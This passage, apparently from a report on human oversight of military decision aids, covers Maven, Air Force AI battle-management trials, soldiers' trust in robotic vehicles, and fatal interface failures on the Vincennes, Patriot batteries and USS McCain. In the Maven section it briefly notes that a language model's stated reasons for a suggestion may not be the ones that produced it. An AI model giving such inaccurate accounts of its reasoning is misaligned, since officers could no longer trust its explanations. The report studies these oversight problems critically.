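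There is less evidence from working staffs than from laboratories. Most of it is officials' statements about operations and the US Air Force's accounts of its own trials, along with a few studies of soldiers using prototypes.

### What student volunteers leave out

Tests with students can show whether a display is readable, and researchers can recruit enough students to detect small effects. It is harder to predict how a trained military staff's results would differ from theirs.

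Expertise could help staffs judge an AI's advice. A battle manager who knows that an infrared sensor can't see through thick cloud can reject a plan that relies on one, whatever the display shows. But expertise could also do harm, because confident people are more likely to overrule correct advice. The few experiments with professionals, such as the nuclear crews, gave mixed results.

The software's error rate may matter more than whether the participants are students or officers. The Recommender in the 2024 vehicle experiment erred so often that students met a mistake every couple of minutes. An officer whose software is wrong three times in 100 gets much less practice at spotting mistakes. If staffs catch a smaller share of errors when a program is more reliable, as Gegoff and colleagues' participants did, student experiments understate how often staffs accept a bad recommendation when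 one occurs.

The programs tested in the laboratory also had a constant error rate. In war the rate changes with the weather, software updates and enemy decoys. A staff may also never learn whether the vehicle it destroyed was a missile launcher or a lorry, which leaves it little evidence for correcting its trust in the program.

### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Maven Smart System combines drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents on one live map. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. Computer-vision models search the video and satellite images, and the system marks each possible target with a yellow box on the user's screen.

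In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user clicks on a detected target and sees the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staff used to move detections from one system to the next by hand, which was slow but gave several people a reason to look at each one.

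CSIS describes these demonstrations without mentioning the age of the data or the confidence behind a label. The classified version may well show both. In the SAT model's terms, however, a comparison of time, distance and fuel covers the proposed action and part of the reasoning but little of the uncertainty.

A language model lets users question all this in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Palantir, the main contractor, also provides tools for analysing uploaded documents and for setting up assistants with access to an organisation's information. An anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold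 increase from computer vision. As the experiments on chains of thought showed, the reasons such a model gives for a suggestion may not be the ones that produced it.

The language model inside Maven is also changing. It was Anthropic's Claude until 2026, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from their work for it. Several competitors have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Staff officers who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for the next model.

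James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users do not work on targeting. Maven's newer uses include logistics, force readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

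CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. That average covers the whole force, and staffs may have prepared many targets before the war, so it does not show how long any officer spent on any target.

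Neither figure measures accuracy. If staffs had misidentified one target in 100, the total would include 130 mistakes. A strike in the same war hit a school in Minab. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it presents is about speed and staff numbers. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A staff that small has far fewer people who could notice a mistake.

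### The Air Force's decision sprints

The nearest thing to an experiment on military staffs is a series of two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams watch air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then build tools for one part of their work. The battle managers try the tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas. Each 2025 sprint covered a different decision:

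| | DASH 1 (April 2025) | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide what can and may be done about a target or other object | Match a weapon to a target | Plan the whole action, with supporting forces |
| Speed | Seven times faster with the tools | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against 19 minutes for people |
| Options | Three times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | Not reported |
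| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's | 97% of the best tool's plans usable, against 48% of people's |

The figures in the table are official. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives those for the first sprint, in which US and Canadian battle managers took part. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War) gives those for the second. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the results of the third, a coalition trial with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Air Force led the trials and measured the results. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with equipment, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second sprint, but the official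 account includes no workload figures.

Some of the comparisons were set up in ways that favour the software. In the first sprint, the battle managers worked through similar scenarios first without the tools and then with them, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In the third, the 97 percent is for the best of the tools from seven teams, while the 48 percent is for typical human performance. Henley doesn't report how the other tools did, how many plans the evaluators judged, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison between people and machines came with plenty of caveats.

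Counts of options are even harder to interpret, because a commander will carry out only one plan and accounts of the same trial support a factor of about 3, 30 or 400. According to the official account of the second sprint, the software produced 30 times as many options as people did. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, remembered the software producing about ten options in eight seconds and people producing three in 16 minutes, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Breaking Defense (2025) used those figures to calculate a 400-fold advantage in options per second.

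Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, although Ohlund expected a single fix to raise that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about 90 of every 300 plans are invalid, and no crew can read 300 plans to find them. According to DefenseScoop, the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. The crew therefore depends on the few top-ranked plans, but the official figures don't include a separate validity rate for those.

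The errors were subtle. Claude gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected people to keep reviewing the plans for the foreseeable future. Mercado and colleagues' agent also made errors by missing a relevant fact, and showing its reasoning helped people catch them. A line reading "Weather not used" might therefore have helped here.

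The next sprint did not show whether the software would repeat the infrared mistake. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed, and the software had little opportunity to make the same mistake. Ohlund's team observed no "hallucinations" (invented or irrelevant output) in the third sprint, which is encouraging, but the infrared mistake was a different kind of error.

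First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, was sceptical going into the third sprint. Her trust increased because she found that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. This sounds like calibrated trust, since she treated the output as a draft, but it is one officer's account, quoted by the Air Force's press office.

### Several tools behind one screen

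In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a larger trial called MASH. One tool proposed what to do about a target, a second chose the weapon and a third planned the supporting forces, and each could come from a different company. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that members of the Space Force worked beside the airmen for the first time and that both groups looked for faults in the software's logic. Captain Adam Sochia said the tool let his team finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though by then the team had also had a week's practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing, so the trial has produced only early trends.

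Chaining the tools compounds their errors. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, err independently and don't correct earlier mistakes, the final plan is sound about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Laboratory experiments have usually instead given people one recommender, whose mistakes they can learn to expect.

The trial's designers also gave operators the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it, which makes the tools easier to use. But a battle manager who has learned that one company's planner handles fuel poorly may not know when that planner is running. The screen would have to show which tool was used for each step to prevent this.

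A further sprint in July 2026 put a member of the Space Force in charge of the crew and changed the rules of engagement during the battle. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the research lead, Elizabeth Frost, as finding that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures for speed or valid plans. Such figures would be useful because the scenario resembled a command post more than most laboratory scenarios do.

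### Soldiers who left the automation off

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on 12 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020 who controlled armed, uncrewed vehicles from inside modified armoured ones, in field exercises and with live ammunition. Unlike most laboratory volunteers, these soldiers could do much of the work by hand, and they often did.

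Four robotic-vehicle crews fired at targets in seven engagements each and reached a qualifying score in 23 of the 28, but their trust in the vehicles was low. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators who drove the vehicles rated them 1.57 for trustworthiness, and the gunners rated them 3.50. Both groups rated the vehicles' autonomous abilities lower, the operators at 1.43 and the gunners at 2.00. The soldiers were slow to adopt the technology even after substantial training.

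Brewer and colleagues offer several reasons for driving by hand. The equipment was new and still in development, the displays had technical faults, and the vehicles could drive themselves only slowly, for safety. They also mention a possible lack of transparency when something failed. The study can't separate the effect of transparency from the effects of the other factors. With a prototype this unreliable, driving by hand may have been the right decision.

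The gunners rated the self-driving function poorly although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners picked up the opinion from the operators beside them, which could not have happened in an experiment with a single operator. On a staff, one respected officer's bad experience with a tool could make a whole section stop using it, and one enthusiast could persuade a section to use it more.

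Attitudes to Maven also seem to vary by rank. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's adoption of the system, told Forces News for *Melting the frozen middle* in November 2026 that admirals and generals support it, while officers of his own rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". All 32 NATO members have access to Maven, and David considers the reluctance dangerous. He may be right, but those officers also have to answer for the staff's work, and he gave no evidence on whether their doubts are justified.

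Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force's plans depend on whether its people come to trust AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. These have to come from the organisation, not from better displays. Without the authority to act on an agent's output, an airman who trusts it will behave the same way as one who doesn't.

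### How a caveat disappears on the way to the commander

A display can inform only the person who looks at it. On a staff, that person usually passes on a conclusion. Suppose the drone picture of the lorry beside the wood goes through four sets of hands, with invented figures:

| Who | What they see | What the next person does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Picture from 06:00, label "launcher", 70% likely, wood in background | The 70% and the wood |
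| Targeting officer | "Launcher, seen 06:00, checked by analyst" | The time of the picture |
| Planner | "Launcher. Aircraft A, 12 minutes, 95% chance of a hit" | What the 95% refers to |
| Commander | "Option 1: destroy launcher. 95%" | |

The 95 percent is the chance of hitting the spot. If there is also a 70 percent chance that the lorry is a launcher, and an 80 percent chance that it is still there, the chance of destroying a launcher is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 53 percent. Each screen might have done well in a transparency experiment, and everyone passed on something true. The caveats were lost because a target list has no column for uncertainty, senior officers want short briefings, and each person assumed that the one before had dealt with the uncertainty. A language model that summarises the target list can't restore the caveats, because they aren't in it.

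Good commanders do ask, but the analyst who remembers the wood may be asleep, and hundreds of targets a day leave time for few such questions. No experiment described here has followed a recommendation through several ranks to see which caveats are passed on, so the example shows how caveats can be lost but not how often this happens.

A country that shares intelligence with an ally may deliberately remove details that would reveal how it got the information. This can make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose a staff starts with even odds that a lorry is a launcher, and a report based on a drone picture raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second report of the same strength, this time from an ally, would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, if it were independent. If it rests on the same drone picture, the probability is still 80 percent, but a staff that can't see the source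 can't tell which figure is right.

In a coalition, a "caveat" is a limit that a government sets on what its forces may do. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, describes staffs tracking these caveats in "enormous spreadsheets" while also dealing with incompatible networks and conflicting secrecy rules. Software could help by keeping the limits in one place, applying complicated disclosure rules and translating between languages. CSET finds that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic, including distrust between partners and distrust of the technology. A program that attached each nation's limits to a proposed strike would help only if the nations agreed to enter them.

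### Which findings carry over?

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from staffs and soldiers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation makes decisions faster | Speed gains in the sprints with published figures | Confirmed, though the Air Force measured its own trials |
| Software can err by missing a fact the operator has | Infrared weapon proposed in cloud | Confirmed by an example |
| Unexplained failures lead to disuse | Fort Carson crews worked by hand | Consistent, in 12 soldiers with a prototype |
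| Crews with a software teammate work more slowly than crews with a human one | Battle managers worked faster with the tools | Contradicted for planning tools, which need less conversation than a pilot |
| Showing the reasoning raises the hit rate | No official account describes a comparison of displays | Untested |
| Showing the reasoning often leaves people accepting as much wrong advice | No official count of bad plans that officers accepted | Untested |

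The findings most relevant to transparency remain untested. The sprints' organisers let each software team design its own display, which is a sensible way to find good tools quickly. But a tool with a clear display may also have had a better algorithm, so its results can't isolate the effect of the display.

If the figures from the third sprint are even roughly right, they also undermine an assumption behind much of the laboratory work, that people know the task well enough to correct the tool. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students were better at the task than the Recommender. In the coalition trial, 48 percent of people's own plans were usable, compared with 97 percent of the best tool's. By the earlier inequality, people choosing whether to accept advice that is right 97 percent of the time improve on it only if they reject wrong advice at more than 32 times the rate at which they reject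 right advice. The students with the fuller display rejected wrong advice at about eight times the rate at which they rejected right advice.

Battle managers may do better than that, because recognising a bad plan is often easier than writing a good one. An officer who would need 19 minutes to draft a route might see in seconds that a proposed route crosses an air-defence site. The official accounts of the sprints give the number of plans that people and software produced, and how fast, but not how many bad plans the officers caught.

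## How has poor interface design contributed to fatal errors?

The Air Force chooses which figures from its trials to publish, but after a fatal accident, investigators can compare a machine's records with what its crew remembers. They did so after a US cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988 and after a US destroyer hit a tanker in 2017. Less is publicly known about the two friendly aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003. None of these systems used machine learning, but in each case people acted on what a computer showed them.

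### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane the whole way. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

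| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending an airliner's code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | A military code; aircraft tagged "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | F-14 closing; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | One operator recalls a descent beginning |
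| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending |

The airliner had not descended before the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to the wreckage falling past that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

The F-14 label came from a transponder reply. Warships identify aircraft by sending a signal that triggers a coded reply, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 replied with a code that airliners use. On a separate indicator, one operator also saw a second code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the indicator still picked up replies from the distance of the airfield, because its range setting did not follow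 the selected aircraft. Fogarty thought the second code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground rather than from Flight 655.

Another operator interrogated the airliner again and received only the airliner's code. A colleague still tagged it "F-14" on the ship's large displays, and the tag did not show that it was based on a single reply that had not been repeated.

The four large displays, each 42 inches square, were the main source of visual information for the captain and senior staff. They showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on read-outs at individual consoles. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the current one. Captain Rogers kept his display on the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about aircraft.

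In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, an operator began reporting a falling altitude, eventually shouting, although the operator's read-out showed it rising. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking, and explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's own read-out would have exposed the error. Even a single reading above 12,000 feet would have contradicted a report of a descent from 11,000.

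Fogarty suggested that the operator might have mixed up altitude and distance, or read out distances that others took for altitudes. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have taken miles for thousands of feet.

Another explanation involves track numbers, the labels that computers give to each aircraft. Flight 655 was first labelled 4474 and then 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had given it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but by then the computer had given that number to a US Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, uses Fogarty's data to examine whether this kind of mix-up explains the reports of a descent.

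Fogarty had ruled out a confusion of tracks because no two aircraft carried the number 4131 at once, but somebody could still have asked about an old number. His timeline records an operator calling up 4474 at 06:52 and finding an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The speed fits the crew's memories well, but the timing fits less well, since the ship's system dropped 4474 forty seconds later, apparently before the main reports of a descent began. The tapes did not preserve the actions at Rogers's console, so there is no record of what he called up.

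The large display may also have misled the crew. The airliner's route was a corridor 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of the air-warfare adviser showed it as a single line, drawn slightly off the true centre. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. Rogers counted this distance as a sign of hostility because the airliners he had seen kept to the centre line. Showing the corridor as a shaded band would have made the deviation look much less suspicious.

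The system held the correct altitude, but the people making the decision did not see it, so the failure began at the first step from information to outcome. They also put too much trust in each other's reports, rather than in the automation. Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path, the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and other characteristics.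 As the Tornado began to descend, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated it, got no reply and fired.

The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide. The British inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its path to change. A plain symbol could not have shown the crew how loosely or briefly the track fitted the criteria, and the inquiry's published summary mentions no other indication of confidence.

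Because of other failures, the battery's crew lacked evidence that might have shown them the symbol was wrong. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the airmen didn't know. Some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, so the airmen may have been looking at correctly set switches on a device that wasn't working.

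Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing one person, after classifying it as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses and found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to the war. The system was largely automatic and operators had learned to trust it, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

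Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, even very accurate software would often be wrong when it labelled something a missile. If it recognised every real missile and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missile labels alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of the objects labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. This error rate is hypothetical, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war were friendly fire, which matches two aircraft in 11 engagements.

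The symbol for an anti-radiation missile was probably even less reliable than that, since all nine of the enemy missiles were ballistic. If Iraq fired few or no anti-radiation missiles, nearly every such symbol was false. By the formula given earlier, a crew that considered killing two allies as bad as losing the battery should fire only if the symbol is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The crew did not know that probability and could not infer it from a good record against ballistic missiles.

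The crew's training had not prepared them to doubt the label either. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

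The Patriot crew understood the symbol as its designers intended, but they had no way to judge whether this particular label deserved the trust they had learned to give the system as a whole. A person made the decision to fire, but had almost nothing to base it on except the computer's conclusion.

### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The US destroyer John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. The crew steered the ship and set its speed from touch-screen consoles, which had replaced its traditional controls a year earlier. The sailor at the "helm" console normally controlled both, but a second sailor at the neighbouring "lee helm" could take over speed control.

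Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) records the ship's movements. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, reconstructed what the sailors thought was happening:

| Local time | What the ship was doing | What the bridge crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 04:36 | Steering switched to a backup mode | The captain has more direct control |
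| 05:20 | Steering passes to the lee helm | The helm still has it |
| 05:21 | Course 228°, 20 knots, beginning to turn left | The steering has failed |
| 05:22 | Course 216°, left propeller slowing, right one still near full speed | Both propellers are slowing |
| 05:23 | Course 194°, 15.8 knots, turning faster | Nobody can explain the turn |
| 05:24 | Collision, on a course of about 177° | |

The trouble began with false alarms. Miller and colleagues report that the system issued alerts on 63 occasions that August, about three a day, mostly about the steering. It classed more than 60 faults as "major", although the crew fixed most of them quickly, so the label no longer helped anyone identify serious faults. Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the captain, had come to distrust the automation. After another false alarm at about 04:35, he ordered the helm into backup mode.

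In the normal mode, steering moved from one console to another only after the sailors at both had pressed a button. Backup mode removed this safeguard and let any station take over the steering, so that the crew could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. Sanchez did not know about this risk, and the ship's manual was three years out of date.

At about 05:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time, and ordered the lee helm to take over speed control. While the sailors were transferring it, control of the steering moved to the lee helm too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken the steering unintentionally, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. All three sailors at the consoles denied touching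 a control that could have transferred the steering.

Each console showed which station had the steering, but in a small box, in green text slightly larger than 12-point type, and neither sailor noticed it. When the helmsman turned the wheel and the ship did not respond, he called out a loss of steering. The crew spent their three remaining minutes dealing with this nonexistent fault. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) states that they could have steered the ship throughout.

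A second hidden change unlinked the two propellers, which were normally "ganged" so that slowing one also slowed the other. The link was lost when the sailors transferred the propellers to the lee helm one at a time. The lee helmsman remembered ticking a box to restore it, but the ship's records show that the propellers stayed separate. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman set the left shaft to 44 revolutions a minute while the right one remained set at 87. The uneven thrust pushed the ship further to the left, towards the tanker.

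Sanchez saw that the rudder indicator read zero degrees. The reading was correct, but it made the turn more confusing because the propellers were now causing much of it. To understand the turn, Sanchez needed to see the rudder, both shafts and the state of the link together.

The crew also had a button that would have returned steering to the helm, and the NTSB found that pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. The helmsman thought it sent control to a station at the stern, according to Paradies's (2019) summary of the board's report. In ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, journalists who rebuilt the consoles found that the Navy's manual never mentioned the button for linking the propellers and did not fully explain how to divide the controls in backup mode.

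On the McCain, Sanchez's justified distrust of the alarms led him to give up a part of the automation that would have protected the ship. Later, the consoles displayed the fact that mattered most, but the crew did not understand what was happening. Adding information would not have fixed this second problem.

### Stress, training and command

Investigators and officials have offered other explanations for all three cases, and these have strong evidence behind them.

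No display on the Vincennes had shown the aircraft descending. The operator's read-out showed it climbing, so poor layout alone can't explain the report of a descent. Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new data to fit. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the gun battle was still going on. One gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

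The crew's organisation also weakened its checks. The officer who should have coordinated the ship's air defence was inexperienced and acted largely as a console operator. The captain's adviser had to assess the aircraft and also handle radio traffic about both the air and surface battles. The internal voice circuit was so busy that people struggled to pass on information.

The crew of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing, and two of them recalled identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. Their captain judged it no threat. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that he took it for an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes crew a better picture than his own. The Sides was not in the gun battle, which suggests that stress and expectation mattered. But it also had different equipment, and the airliner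 was not flying straight at it, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

A better altitude display might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the false reports of a descent probably did not determine the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering. Crist thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal. Both men accepted that the captain had acted reasonably given what he knew. Crowe still recommended that the large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary promised both modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

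The evidence that the display contributed is weakest for the Tornado shootdown. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the faulty IFF, but not the screen. It concluded that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's displays along with its software and operating rules, but the board's full report is classified. Showing the crew how confident the system was in its classification might have made them hesitate, but the figure might equally have been high, because the Tornado met the classification criteria.

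The evidence is strongest for the McCain. The NTSB found that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", but it named the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. The lee helmsman was acutely fatigued. The petty officer responsible for teaching others to use the system had received less than an hour of instruction, and the helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times before that night.

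Another accident supports the Navy's emphasis on its crews. Two months earlier, the USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer from the same fleet without the new touch screens, had hit a cargo ship, killing seven sailors. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* call both collisions avoidable. Overworked and poorly trained crews could evidently have a fatal collision even when using the old controls. But the error on the McCain required a console that let one station take the steering without the other's agreement and showed the transfer in small print.

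Ship's records are useful for distinguishing a malfunction from a misunderstanding. They confirm that the Vincennes's radar tracked a climbing aircraft and that the McCain's steering worked. Finding out how the same crew would have done under the same stress with a clearer screen requires an experiment, like those the Navy funded after the Vincennes shootdown.

Training and design are also hard to separate in principle. If sailors need a day's practice to use a console safely and the Navy gives them an hour, one can blame either the console or the training. Designers, however, usually know roughly how much training a service provides, so a control that only experts can use safely is a poor choice for a ship whose newest sailors take the helm.

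### The mechanisms, and what carries over to AI

In these accidents, interfaces misled their users in at least six ways. The last column gives invented examples of how each could recur in a command post that uses machine learning.

| Mechanism | Accident | Link that fails | Possible recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value without its trend | Vincennes: altitude | Information → understanding | A target's score reads 0.70, with no sign that it was 0.95 an hour ago |
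| A hidden mode | McCain: steering and propellers; Vincennes: IFF range setting | Information → understanding | A planner switches to a backup model and the screen looks the same |
| An ambiguous reference | Vincennes: track 4474 | Information → understanding | Two merged databases use one number for different buildings |
| A silent failure | Tornado: IFF | Information → understanding | A video feed stops, but its last detections stay on the map |
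| A label without confidence | Vincennes: "F-14"; Patriot: missile symbol | Understanding → trust | A box reads "launcher" and omits the 70 percent |
| Alarms without useful priority | McCain: steering faults | Trust → reliance | Every target carries a warning, so officers stop reading them |

Most of these problems do not depend on how the software reaches its conclusions. An officer who can't tell which mode a program is in has the same difficulty whether the program follows written rules or has learned from data. In a 2017 analysis of Patriot published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, John Hawley argues that armed forces adopting autonomous systems can draw on decades of experience, not all of it positive, with highly automated weapons.

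Labels are the main exception. The British inquiry could identify Patriot's written criteria as too broad, and engineers could narrow them, but a neural network has no written criteria to correct. Designers could display the network's score for each label, but the score might mislead in a case missing from the training data, such as a Tornado returning with a failed transponder.

On the Vincennes, the adviser stopped looking at the read-out because trusted colleagues were telling him what it showed. A language model that writes fluent summaries of sensor data could have the same effect. An officer who reads "contact descending, increasing speed" needs, as the adviser did, to see the altitude and its recent history on the same screen.

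Investigators will also need better records than Fogarty had. The Vincennes's tapes preserved the radar data but not the captain's display, which is partly why the argument about track 4474 has lasted so long. An inquiry into a decision made with a language model would need the model's version, the documents it retrieved, its exact output and a record of what was on each officer's screen.

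## What does the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, show about warnings that go unused?

The Pentagon published Fogarty's investigation of the Vincennes in the year of the shootdown. It has been slower to account for the missile strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 15 October that the inquiry had been almost finished for months, and that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, were withholding it until at least after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. The publicly available evidence comes from satellite images, unnamed officials and a UN investigation, and these sources disagree on some important points.

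### The strike

The attack came on the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran. According to the UN's reconstruction, summarised in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), two munitions hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School a short time apart, between 10:30 and 11:30. The first struck the lower storey. Children then went upstairs, where the second killed many of them. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it.

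Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. President Trump suggested that another country could have fired it, but the Pentagon had published footage of its own warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day (TIME, 2026). On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the US military had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. CBS News cited a preliminary assessment that US forces had probably hit the school by mistake, possibly because outdated intelligence still listed the area as part of a military installation. The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. According to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, it has said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base.

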